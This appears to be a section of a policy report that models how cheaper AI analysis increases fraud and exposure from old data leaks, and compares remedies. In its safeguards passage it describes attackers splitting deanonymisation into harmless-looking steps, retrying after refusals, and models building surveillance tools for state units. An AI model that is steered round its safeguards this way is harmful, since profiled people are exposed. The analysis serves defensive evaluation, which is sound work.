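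Police see more of the harm. The FBI collects complaints from victims of online crime, who know what they lost but usually can't tell where the criminal got their details or whether AI was involved. Europol's finding that criminals resell stolen data supports the idea that old leaks cause new harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. A seized computer could be much better evidence than either, because it might hold the leaked files, the owner's conversations with a model and a list of victims. An evaluator should ask both agencies for totals from such cases, with the age of the data and what the model was used for recorded for each case.

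Criminals' private records are another useful source, since criminals have less reason to boast to colleagues than to victims. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes what appears to be a partial leak of a ransomware group's internal chats. KELA (2026), a security company that studied the same group, calls its use of AI practical and selective, which is more modest than what TITAN advertises. Positive Technologies says members discussed using their own models to find valuable files among stolen data. This discussion is weaker evidence than actual use would be, and these files too came from new thefts.

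A larger collection may now exist. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers, linked to the two groups' affiliates, that held the messages and stolen credentials. Researchers with lawful access could classify a random sample of the messages by task. They should also report how many people wrote the messages, because a thousand messages from one person show only that person's habits.

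### Why published cases give a distorted picture

An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. Paquette reports that the French hacker used at least one Chinese model as well as Claude, so even a full record of the Claude conversations would omit part of the work. According to a report quoted in Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise*, The Gentlemen used open-weight models with their safety filters removed, and no provider can monitor those models. The group had 483 victims in under a year, but that figure covers everything it did, with or without AI.

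Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". A lone hacktivist with a political search engine makes a better case study than 500 people who each used a model to tidy a list of old passwords, even if the 500 do more harm in total.

Suppose 1,000 people use AI to exploit old leaks in a year. Half use open models, 300 use other companies' services and 200 use one particular company's. That company catches 40 of them and publishes the two most interesting cases. The next year, the number of misusers stays the same, but the company catches 80 and publishes four cases because its detection has improved. The company could check whether better detection explains the increase by running its new detection system on a sample of the previous year's conversations, if it still has them.

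AI companies rarely learn what happened to the victims. Anthropic says it can't see what influence operations do once they go live, and the same is probably true of most fraud. A model may help someone assemble 10,000 profiles, while the bank that loses money on 50 of them doesn't know a model was involved. Calculating the harm per profile would require records from both the AI company and the bank.

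Reports of an incident can be unreliable because criminals have reasons to exaggerate it and victims have reasons to play it down. In July 2026 a hacker claimed to have stolen information on more than 1,000 politicians and candidates of France's Rassemblement National. *Un hacker revendique le piratage du site du Rassemblement National* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the party admitted only that one account had been compromised. An evaluator should have someone who can lawfully see the data check a sample, rather than average the two claims. The check would show whether the data was new, copied from an older leak or invented.

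Publishing the most notable cases makes a typical case look worse than it is, while undetected misuse and misuse of open models make the total look smaller than it is. These biases do not cancel out, so multiplying the number of published incidents by an average loss would produce a meaningless total. Published incidents are still useful for learning how people misuse old data.

### What a growing stockpile effect would look like

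The clearest sign of uplift would be more fraud traced to old breaches. The evaluator should look at the number of these cases as well as their share of all fraud. Suppose investigators trace 1,000 frauds to recent leaks and 200 to leaks more than two years old. The next year, recent leaks account for only 500 frauds and old leaks still account for 200. The old leaks' share rises from 17% to 29% even though they caused no more fraud. The evaluator should also divide the number of frauds traced to old leaks by the number of people in those leaks, because that population grows every year.

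Errors in leaked data can help investigators trace a fraud. If a loan application in Hunt's name used one of the false birth dates from the National Public Data files, the lender would have good reason to suspect that the details came from the leak. A company can also add invented customers to its database, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to one of those addresses suggests that someone is using the company's data.

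Neither method shows whether AI was involved, but comparing different kinds of leaked data can help. Conventional software already handles tables well, so AI should increase misuse of emails and documents more than misuse of tables. Suppose invented customers in old tables used to attract 10 fraud attempts per 1,000 customers a year and now attract 12, while the rate for those who appear only in old documents has risen from 1 to 6. A general 20% increase in fraud would explain the first change but raise the second rate only to 1.2. The rest of the increase would be fairly good evidence that criminals had found a cheaper way to read documents.

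Prices on criminal markets could give an earlier warning. If models make raw leaks more useful, old collections of documents should become more expensive relative to password lists. Finished profiles should become cheaper, since sellers can produce them with less labour. Asking prices are unreliable, so an evaluator should treat a change as a reason to investigate, not as a measurement of harm.

The best-known public figures, from the Identity Theft Resource Center and TransUnion, do not link individual frauds to the leaks behind them. Alkarmi and colleagues assumed a rate at which leaked records lose their usefulness instead of measuring it. The GAO tried to trace fraud to particular breaches, but its sample ended in 2005. Banks and police forces may hold better records privately. A yearly count of investigated frauds, grouped by the age of the leaked data, would be a large improvement,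 even if investigators could date the data in only a minority of cases.

Such a count could also test the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the estimate implies that 5% of identity fraud depends on having both old leaks and a language model. A random sample of 400 investigated frauds should then include about 20 such cases. If investigators can recognise a quarter of them, they should find about five, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. Finding none would be strong evidence that the estimate is too high. But if investigators can recognise only one in 20, they would find none more than a third of the time even if the estimate were correct, so finding none would be very weak evidence against it.

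## Counting leaked data in a threat model

An evaluator first has to estimate the number of victims per year from the inventory of leaked data, the cost of using it and the limits on cashing out. They can then test that estimate against investigated frauds.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did something similar for nine kinds of cyberattack. They combined the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. They then compared the result with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. None of these four factors is the amount of data that has already leaked, so the calculation proposed here starts from the data instead. It has seven terms:

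| Term | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| People with usable records | N | 20 million |
| Share whose records the actor can reach | a | 100% |
| Share of those whose records the actor joins correctly | j | 100% |
| Cost per target | c | $200 with skilled labour, $4 with a model |
| Share of people whose expected take is above the cost | S(c) | 1/c |
| Cash-out capacity | K | 300,000 people a year |
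| Loss per victim | L | $300 |

people worth pursuing = N × a × j × S(c)

victims per year = K or the number of people worth pursuing, whichever is smaller

yearly harm = victims per year × L

A target is worth pursuing when the expected take exceeds the cost. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that the take must be averaged over failed attempts as well as successful ones, and that the cost includes finding the victim and turning access into money. Suppose an account holds $1,000, one attempt in ten succeeds, and banks recover three quarters of what thieves transfer. The expected take is then $25 per attempt. Banks can recover that much. In five thefts from organisations that Florêncio and Herley list, banks blocked or reversed between 68% and 100% of the money.

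The number of people with usable records can depend on the tool. Carlini and colleagues searched 83,741 scanned pages from the US government's files on the Kennedy assassination for Social Security numbers. A language model found 708 genuine ones, while conventional text recognition and search software found 142. The researchers also translated emails containing passwords into ten languages. The conventional tool found more than 300 passwords in English and about as many in French and Spanish, but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's results varied by no more than 6%. If a leak contains many scans or several languages, the evaluator should count usable records separately for the baseline and the model.

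Matching errors affect two of the terms. Missed matches lower the share of people whose records the actor joins correctly. Wrong matches raise the cost of each correct profile. If a criminal builds two profiles for $4 each and one describes the wrong person, the correct profile has cost $8.

### An invented leak of 20 million people

The example uses the 20 million people with lasting identifiers from the hypothetical leak in the inventory. For x between 1 and 10,000, the share of people from whom a criminal can expect to take more than x dollars is 1/x. One person in ten is therefore worth more than $10 to a criminal, and one in a thousand more than $1,000.

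Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* supports the general shape of this distribution. It describes wealth and fame as extremely concentrated, with fewer than 2% of Americans having above-average wealth. About 10% of the people in the example have an above-average take, so real takes could be more concentrated than the example assumes, though a thief can seldom get at everything a rich person owns. The exact formula is a guess. Its main advantage is simplicity, since halving the cost doubles the number of people worth pursuing.

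If skilled labour costs $200 per target, 100,000 people are worth pursuing. If the cost falls to $4, the most that Lermen and colleagues paid to run their agent on one person, 5 million people are worth pursuing, 50 times as many.

Now suppose criminals can cash out from only 300,000 people a year, perhaps through 60,000 bank accounts that can each handle five transfers before being frozen. Yearly victims then rise 3-fold, from 100,000 to 300,000. The other 4.7 million people would be profitable targets, but the criminals have no way to get the money out.

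When the harm is publishing someone's address or secrets, the "take" is the most an attacker would spend to expose that person. This kind of harm involves no cash-out, so the number of victims could rise 50-fold. That is an upper limit, because somebody has to want to expose each victim. If 1,000 people had a motive, each would have to expose 5,000 others in a year to reach 5 million victims.

The money stolen rises much less than the number of victims, because the people who become worth pursuing last yield the least. In the example, fifty times as many victims lose less than twice as much money in total. Criminals take about $98 million a year when each target costs $200. When each target costs $4, they take $120 million with the cash-out limit and $176 million without it.

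Stolen money is only part of the harm. netwars' *The Sutton effect*, a commentary on a study of three major breaches, gives an average social cost of nearly $300 per victim for 2021. At $300 per victim, yearly harm would rise from $30 million to $90 million with the cash-out limit, and to $1.5 billion without it. A flat $300 probably overstates the harm to someone who loses $5, so the evaluator should report the result with and without this figure.

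### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Yearly victims without a model | Yearly victims with a model | Rise | Rise with no cash-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3-fold | 50-fold |
| 12 million people | 60,000 | 300,000 | 5-fold | 50-fold |
| 30 million people | 150,000 | 300,000 | 2-fold | 50-fold |
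| Labour costs $20 | 300,000 | 300,000 | None | 5-fold |
| The model costs $20 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| One target in ten becomes a victim | 10,000 | 300,000 | 30-fold | 50-fold |
| Capacity of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None | 50-fold |
| Capacity of 1 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 10-fold | 50-fold |
| Share above x is 1/x^0.8 | 289,000 | 300,000 | 4% | 23-fold |
| Share above x is 1/x^1.2 | 35,000 | 300,000 | 9-fold | 109-fold |

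For fraud, the result depends mostly on how much spare cash-out capacity criminals had before they used a model. The exact cost of the model hardly matters below about $67, because criminals then have more people worth pursuing than they can cash out from.

For exposure, the cost of doing the work without a model matters much more. If an evaluator assumes $200 of manual labour when conventional software would let the same person do the job for $20, the evaluator would report a 50-fold rise when the true figure is 5-fold. The distribution of takes also matters a great deal but is harder to check.

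The 50-fold figure is the same whatever the size of the leak, but the number of people it represents is not. With the cash-out limit, a smaller leak produces a larger proportional rise because it left more cash-out capacity unused before AI made the data usable. An evaluator should therefore report the number of extra victims along with the ratio.

The table also assumes that criminals can tell who is valuable before they pay for a full profile. If they can't, they have to compare the cost per target with the average take, about $10 in the example. At $200 per target they would pursue nobody, and at $4 they would pursue all 20 million people. Herley shows how hard this selection can be. If one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts, the criminal needs a sign that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among everyone else. A leaked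 job title or bank balance might be enough, and a language model could look for subtler signs in the files.

Most of the terms are uncertain, and an evaluator who multiplies all the low values together, and then all the high ones, will get too wide a range. Murray and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from each term's range and examined the spread of the results. Suppose five terms could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of 32-fold either way. If the errors are independent, a range with the same level of confidence as the individual terms' ranges is only about 4.7-fold either way.

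Murray and colleagues also asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chances of success. Cash-out capacity and loss per victim are also quantities, so they probably need the widest ranges and the most research.

### Old data and new breaches

The example so far assumes that criminals with enough capacity can reach everyone worth pursuing within a year. But a fall in cost opens up the backlog of old data only once. After working through that backlog, criminals who can exploit each person only once depend on new breaches.

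Suppose new breaches expose another 1 million people a year. With no cash-out limit and a cost of $4, there would be 5 million victims in the first year and 250,000 in each later year. An evaluator who assumed every year would match the first would overstate the later harm 20-fold.

A cash-out limit delays the harm from the backlog, but prevents it only to the extent that data expires before criminals use it. Suppose 5% of the unused records become useless each year as people die or freeze their credit. Even with no new breaches, the 5 million people worth pursuing would keep criminals working at full capacity for 12 years. About 3.7 million of them would become victims, and the other 1.3 million would escape because their data expired first. If half of the unused records expired each year, as might happen with passwords, the backlog would last just over four years and produce about 1.2 million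 victims.

The rise in fraud stays at 3-fold each year only if criminals can defraud the same people again. Otherwise, criminals paying $200 per target use up their 100,000 people in the first year and find only 5,000 new ones in each later year. Criminals with a model can still find 300,000 victims in the backlog in the second year, so the rise that year would be 60-fold. An evaluator needs evidence on repeat victims before choosing between these figures.

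New breaches may also add less than their size suggests. The study that netwars describes found that the social cost of breaches fell between 2008 and 2021, and its researchers suspect that later breaches added less because the market was already saturated with stolen data.

A new breach adds only the people in it, whereas a fall in cost changes the value of every usable record that has ever leaked. At $4 per target, a breach that exposes 1 million new people adds 250,000 who are worth pursuing. Halving the cost to $2 adds 5 million from data that has already leaked, the same number as 20 such breaches.

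Even trivial details can gain value this way. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally give access to a bank account. Finding the names of a million users' dogs cost far more than the information was worth, so the attack made no sense at scale. That conclusion depended on the cost of the search, and an evaluator has to revisit such conclusions whenever that cost falls.

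### How fast the cost might fall

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The estimate comes from tracking the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. If the $4 cost in the example fell at that rate, it would be 31 cents a year later, and all 20 million people would be worth pursuing.

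The cost of an attack may fall much more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. GPT-4o, released in 2024, already did well at matching records from sanctions lists, so the slower rate may be a better guide for that kind of work. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

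Model fees are also only part of a criminal's costs. Suppose the $4 consists of $3 in model fees and $1 for telephone numbers, bank accounts and someone's time to check the results. If the fees fell 13-fold, the total would fall only 3.25-fold, to $1.23. Even if the model were free, the total would be $1.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in the price of AI itself. After adjusting for capability, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. But the study's index covers models across the whole market, whereas a misuser can choose the cheapest one that works, as in Epoch's method. Zhu also cites *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls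 5- to 10-fold a year.

If the cost in the example fell by 40% in a year, it would reach $2.40, and 8.3 million people would be worth pursuing. Depending on how fast the cost falls, exposure could grow another 1.7-fold or as much as 4-fold within a year. Fraud would not rise unless cash-out capacity also grew.

The cost also depends on the task. When Carlini and colleagues searched the Enron emails for blackmail material, only one of the models they tried could reliably detect an executive's affair. Running that model on all 150 employees' emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person. At $30 per person, only about 670,000 people in the example would be worth pursuing. The evaluator should therefore record the cost of the actual task each time the trial is repeated, and use general price trends only to forecast costs between trials.

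### Harvest now, decrypt later

Governments already plan for stored data that could become more dangerous. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an adversary records encrypted messages today in the hope that a later advance, such as a powerful quantum computer, will make them readable. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

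Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA wants operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break, even though officials see no immediate threat. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still advise businesses to move quickly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026), the NSA also advised operators to inventory the systems that depend on cryptography.

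The comparison with leaked data works best for information that stays sensitive for a long time, as a list of informants might. Nobody can take back the copies in either case, so the danger depends on whether the information will still matter when the advance arrives.

The comparison is weaker on timing. Encrypted messages are unreadable until someone breaks the encryption, when many may become readable at once. Most leaked data is readable already, and more of it gradually becomes worth using as costs fall, so there may be no single date to prepare for. The likely actors also differ. Recording foreign communications for years takes the resources of an intelligence agency, but anyone can download some breach corpora. A bank can also make a leaked card number worthless by replacing the card, but nobody can change a message that an adversary has recorded.

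Some leaks raise both problems. A stolen backup that is still encrypted adds nobody to the count of 20 million people whose leaked records are usable, but if the encryption failed, the count would immediately include everyone in the backup.

### An entry for a risk register

A risk register is a list of the risks an organisation tracks, with the evidence for each. The entry below uses the invented example and new invented trial results. Participants build 0.1 correct profiles a day with neither leaks nor a model, 0.6 with leaks alone, 1 with a model alone and 40 with both. At a wage of $120 a day, plus $40 a day in fees for participants with both, each profile costs $200 with leaks alone and $4 with leaks and a model.

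| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Data class | Birth dates and identity numbers of 20 million people, in leaks that anyone can download |
| Actor | Fraud groups whose members cannot program |
| Baseline | The same leaks and conventional tools, at $200 per target; 100,000 victims in the first year |
| Measured interaction | 38.5 correct profiles per person per day |
| Limiting stage | Cash-out, at 300,000 people a year |
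| Uncertainty | 12 to 30 million people and a capacity of 100,000 to 1 million; the central estimate is a 3-fold rise, but it could be anything from none to 17-fold |
| Events that require a new estimate | A change in cash-out capacity, a large breach of people not exposed before, or evidence that criminals can defraud the same people repeatedly |

Exposure needs its own entry even though it uses the same leak, because the actors are different and there is no cash-out stage. The entry's uncertainty field should include how many people want to expose others, since that may be the main limit on exposure.

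The events that trigger a new estimate should be ones that could change the result. A fall in cost from $4 to $2 would not add fraud victims, because cash-out already limits their number, but an easier way to open bank accounts under false names could. For exposure, the same fall in cost would double the number of people worth pursuing, so the exposure entry should state the cost that requires a new estimate, such as $2, and who is responsible for checking it.

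## Choosing responses from the estimate

Nobody can take back leaked data, so a response has to make the data less useful, more expensive to analyse, or harder to act on. Each option changes a different term in the threat model. The table shows four responses, with invented effects, for the example of 20 million people. In that example, using a model costs $4 per target and criminals can cash out from 300,000 people a year.

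| Response | What it changes | Fraud victims a year | People cheap enough to expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 300,000 | 5 million |
| AI safeguards raise the cost to $20 per target | Cost of analysis | 300,000 | 1 million |
| 30% of people freeze their credit | People whose records are usable for fraud | 300,000 | 5 million |
| Banks halve cash-out capacity | Cash-out capacity | 150,000 | 5 million |
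| Companies keep half as many records | People in future breaches | 300,000 at first | 5 million at first |

Only the banks' response lowers the number of fraud victims immediately, and only the safeguards reduce exposure. An evaluator can also calculate what each response costs per victim. If the banks spend $10 million a year to prevent 150,000 frauds, each costs about $67 to prevent. Criminals would drop their least valuable targets first, so the prevented thefts would average only about $92, but the spending would still be worthwhile because that is more than $67.

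### What refusals add to the cost

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block deanonymisation, because their method splits it into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising a profile, searching and ranking. An earlier attack on Anthropic's published interviews also split the work into harmless-looking steps, to get around safeguards, and identified 6 of 24 scientists. When Lermen and colleagues gave an agent the whole task at once, it refused or named nobody for 22 of 33 scientists. That count combines refusals with failed searches, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards helped.

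A real case shows a similar weakness. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two units that it links to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it often did not refuse requests to build surveillance software. The tools included one that linked phone numbers to identities and a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times app, that collected identities from social networks. One unit also analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, so refusing the explicit requests did not prevent profiling.

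A user can also retry after a refusal. In one of Anthropic's Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for "control". If a model refuses 90% of such requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. An evaluator should therefore measure how much effort it takes to finish the whole task with safeguards on, including retries, and put less weight on the refusal rate.

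Misusers will also use whichever tool is cheaper. If safeguards raise the cost to $20 per target but an open model does the same work for $6, the effective cost is $6. The number of people cheap enough to expose falls from 5 million to 3.3 million, instead of to 1 million.

### What account monitoring adds, and its privacy cost

A company that reviews a whole account can notice patterns it would miss in a single request. One request to clean a customer table means little, but it is much more suspicious when a user submits tables from 50 unrelated companies and then asks to rank the people in them by wealth. Companies can also warn each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own service, which led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya.

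Monitoring has to catch misuse before a tool is finished, as a case from Mali shows. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any telephone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that component. Because the platform runs on local models, banning the consultant stopped further design work but left the platform running. Its data came from telephone networks, not leaks, but a finished search engine like fafsearch would also keep working after a ban.

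Stolen AI keys cause a different problem because the account holder is a victim. The company would find nothing wrong by checking who opened the account, so it would have to notice a sudden change in the account's activity.

Monitoring also affects many innocent users. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people exploiting leaks. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 misusers and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the flags will be correct, so the company would need a second check before banning anyone.

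Those flags can cause chats to be stored for years. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic's policy in late 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and safety classifier scores for up to seven. A US court also ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that users had deleted. Stored chats can leak. Mireshghallah and Li mention that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok, and that more than 225,000 OpenAI logins appeared on criminal markets.

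A monitoring system could therefore add to the stockpile it is meant to protect people from. The company could avoid much of this risk by keeping the score but deleting the text soon after a reviewer clears an account. It could then no longer run a better detector on all its old conversations, though it could keep a small random sample for that purpose.

### Making leaked identifiers less useful

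A leaked birth date or identity number is useful for fraud largely because organisations accept knowledge of it as proof of identity. If they stopped, the data would become much less useful for fraud, no matter how many copies exist. Of the responses here, only this one could make old leaks less useful to every fraudster at once, including those who use open models. It would not help someone whose medical history has leaked.

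The main difficulty is that fraudsters can choose where to apply. If half of all lenders stop accepting a birth date and identity number as proof of identity, a fraudster can go to the other half. The amount stolen might fall very little until nearly all lenders have stopped, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

The US Social Security Administration runs an electronic service that lets approved financial institutions check, with the customer's consent, whether a name, birth date and Social Security number match its records. This helps against synthetic identities, because an invented name attached to a child's number should fail the check. But a fraudster who has correctly joined a real person's details will pass it. The service could therefore push criminals from inventing people to impersonating real ones, where better record linkage helps them more.

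An evaluator could better measure the check's effect by introducing it at randomly chosen branches first, then comparing their losses from synthetic identities and impersonation with those at other branches. Counting failed checks wouldn't work, because honest customers also fail when they mistype a number or change their name. Lenders' exposure to synthetic identities has fallen since 2024, but no breakdown shows how much of the fall is due to checks like this one.

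Passkeys are a response to leaked passwords. The user's device holds a secret key and the website holds only a matching public key, so a thief who copies the website's database gets nothing that can log in. Google reported in 2019 that physical security keys, which work on the same principle, stopped all of the automated login attempts, bulk phishing and targeted attacks it studied. Codes sent by text message stopped all of the automated attempts, 96% of the bulk phishing and 76% of the targeted attacks. Credential stuffing is automated, so even text-message codes should greatly reduce the value of an old password list.

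In the hypothetical leak from the inventory, about 4.1 million people had a leaked password that still opened their email. If half of them switched to passkeys, about 2 million would remain at risk. The switch helps only if the website stops accepting the old password. Passkeys also don't protect a session cookie that malware steals after the user logs in.

A credit freeze stops a credit bureau from giving a person's file to new lenders, which makes it hard to open an account in that person's name. Freezes have been free in the United States since 2018, and parents can request them for children under 16. They are less reliable against synthetic identities, because a bureau may create a separate file when someone uses a child's Social Security number with a different name. They don't prevent blackmail or the takeover of existing accounts.

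Credit freezes can protect the people who use them without reducing the number of victims. If 30% of the 20 million people in the example froze their credit, 3.5 million others would still be worth pursuing, and criminals could cash out from only 300,000. More than 94% would have to freeze their credit before the number of victims fell. Even at 30%, though, criminals would earn less because some of their most valuable targets would be out of reach. If rich and poor people were equally likely to freeze their credit, yearly takings would fall from about $120 million to $89 million.

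Keeping data for less time reduces only future leaks. A company that gains a million customers a year can lose 10 million people's records in one breach if it keeps them for ten years, but only 3 million if it deletes them after three. A shorter retention limit might have removed the closed accounts in Carhartt's leaked files. Companies could also strip identifying details from stored messages, although Lermen and colleagues note that even text anonymised by a language model retains some clues.

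Shorter retention would reduce some harms sooner than others. In the earlier example, new breaches made another 250,000 people a year worth exposing at $4 each. Halving the number of people in those breaches would cut that to 125,000 from the first year. But the same policy might not reduce the number of fraud victims for more than a decade, because criminals would need almost 17 years to work through the backlog of 5 million people at 300,000 a year, or 12 years if 5% of the unused records expired each year.

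### Identifiability in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection regulators, explains this test in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Means may fall outside the test if they are impossible, prohibited by law, or involve disproportionate time, cost and labour.

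The last of these resembles practical obscurity, so a fall in the cost of labour can change how the law classifies a dataset. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and notes that a leak can give someone new data to link with. If the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again, and the organisation that controls it is accountable for processing it. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice.

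The EDPB's advice on motives is close to the calculation in the threat model. It warns organisations against assuming that nobody would want to identify people in a dataset, and says they should consider how far the value of the identified data would offset the cost of identification. An evaluator's measured cost per correct match would be direct evidence of that cost. But the EDPB does not say at what cost the effort becomes disproportionate, so a drop from $200 to $4 would not by itself show that the effort is no longer disproportionate.

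Organisations can normally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use unlawful means. Such evidence might include weak enforcement or earlier breaches in comparable situations. An organisation that publishes a supposedly anonymous dataset may therefore have to consider whether someone could match it with a breach corpus.

Whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. IAPP's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* describes a September 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's highest court held that data with names replaced by codes is not automatically personal for everyone who receives it. A research institute with no way to identify patients might hold anonymous data, while the hospital that supplied it holds personal data. The institute's data could become personal if a leak or a cheaper tool allowed it to identify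 the patients.

EU governments are also negotiating changes to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Nothing is law yet, and the European Parliament will probably set its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

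### Should companies reassess old breaches?

Under the GDPR, a company must report a breach to its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In separate guidance on breach notification, the EDPB says that the risk may change over time and that the company would then have to reassess it. Its example is a leak of encrypted data whose key turns out to be compromised. The company may then have to report a breach that it did not have to report before.

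The same reasoning could apply when analysis becomes cheaper, although the guidance does not mention this. Suppose a clinic lost 50,000 appointment notes without names in 2022 and rated the risk low because identifying each patient would take $200 of skilled work. If a model can now do it for $4, the reason for the low rating no longer holds. The patients are in much the same position as if the notes had been encrypted and someone had found the key.

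A company can't review every old breach whenever a new model comes out, and it may have deleted the contact details it would need to warn people. People who receive too many warnings may also ignore them. A narrower duty to reassess breaches would avoid most of these problems. Companies would have to reassess a breach only if it exposed lasting attributes, they had rated the risk low because the data was hard to read or join, and the cost of reading or joining it had since fallen at least tenfold. They would need to record the reason for each rating when they made it.

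The guidance also suggests that a company may not need to report the disclosure of data that was already public. That exception now needs more care, because a list that joins 10,000 people's public addresses to their public posts may be much more dangerous than the separate sources.

LexBlog (2025) describes a Commission proposal to loosen reporting rules by requiring reports to regulators only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, and by extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, support both changes because they would reduce paperwork without weakening protection, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. The changes may not weaken protection against the risk that exists on the day of the breach, but regulators would know about fewer of the leaks that could become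 dangerous later, and an inventory based on their records would have larger gaps.

### Future harm in court

American federal courts require people who sue to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when nobody has used their leaked data yet. The leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), involved bad record linkage. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only their first and last names. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to seek damages over the flags because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the risk of a business seeing the flag later was not enough on its own.

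Lower courts have applied this idea to breaches in different ways. In *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), the federal appeals court in New York considered whether a thief had targeted the data, whether anyone had misused part of it, and how sensitive it was. The misuse factor counts against people in the latent stockpile, whose data by definition has not yet caused harm. But in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the same court let a former employee sue after an intruder obtained her name and Social Security number, without requiring that fraud had already occurred.

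The EU's highest court has been more open to such claims. After a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, it ruled in December 2023 that fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation. The following month, it ruled that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough, in a case where a shop gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within about half an hour.

Evidence that misuse has become easier could make a future harm look less speculative in either system, but it would not show which company caused the harm. If five companies have leaked the same identity number, the risk from all five leaks rises when the number becomes easier to misuse, and the victim may never learn which copy the fraudster used.
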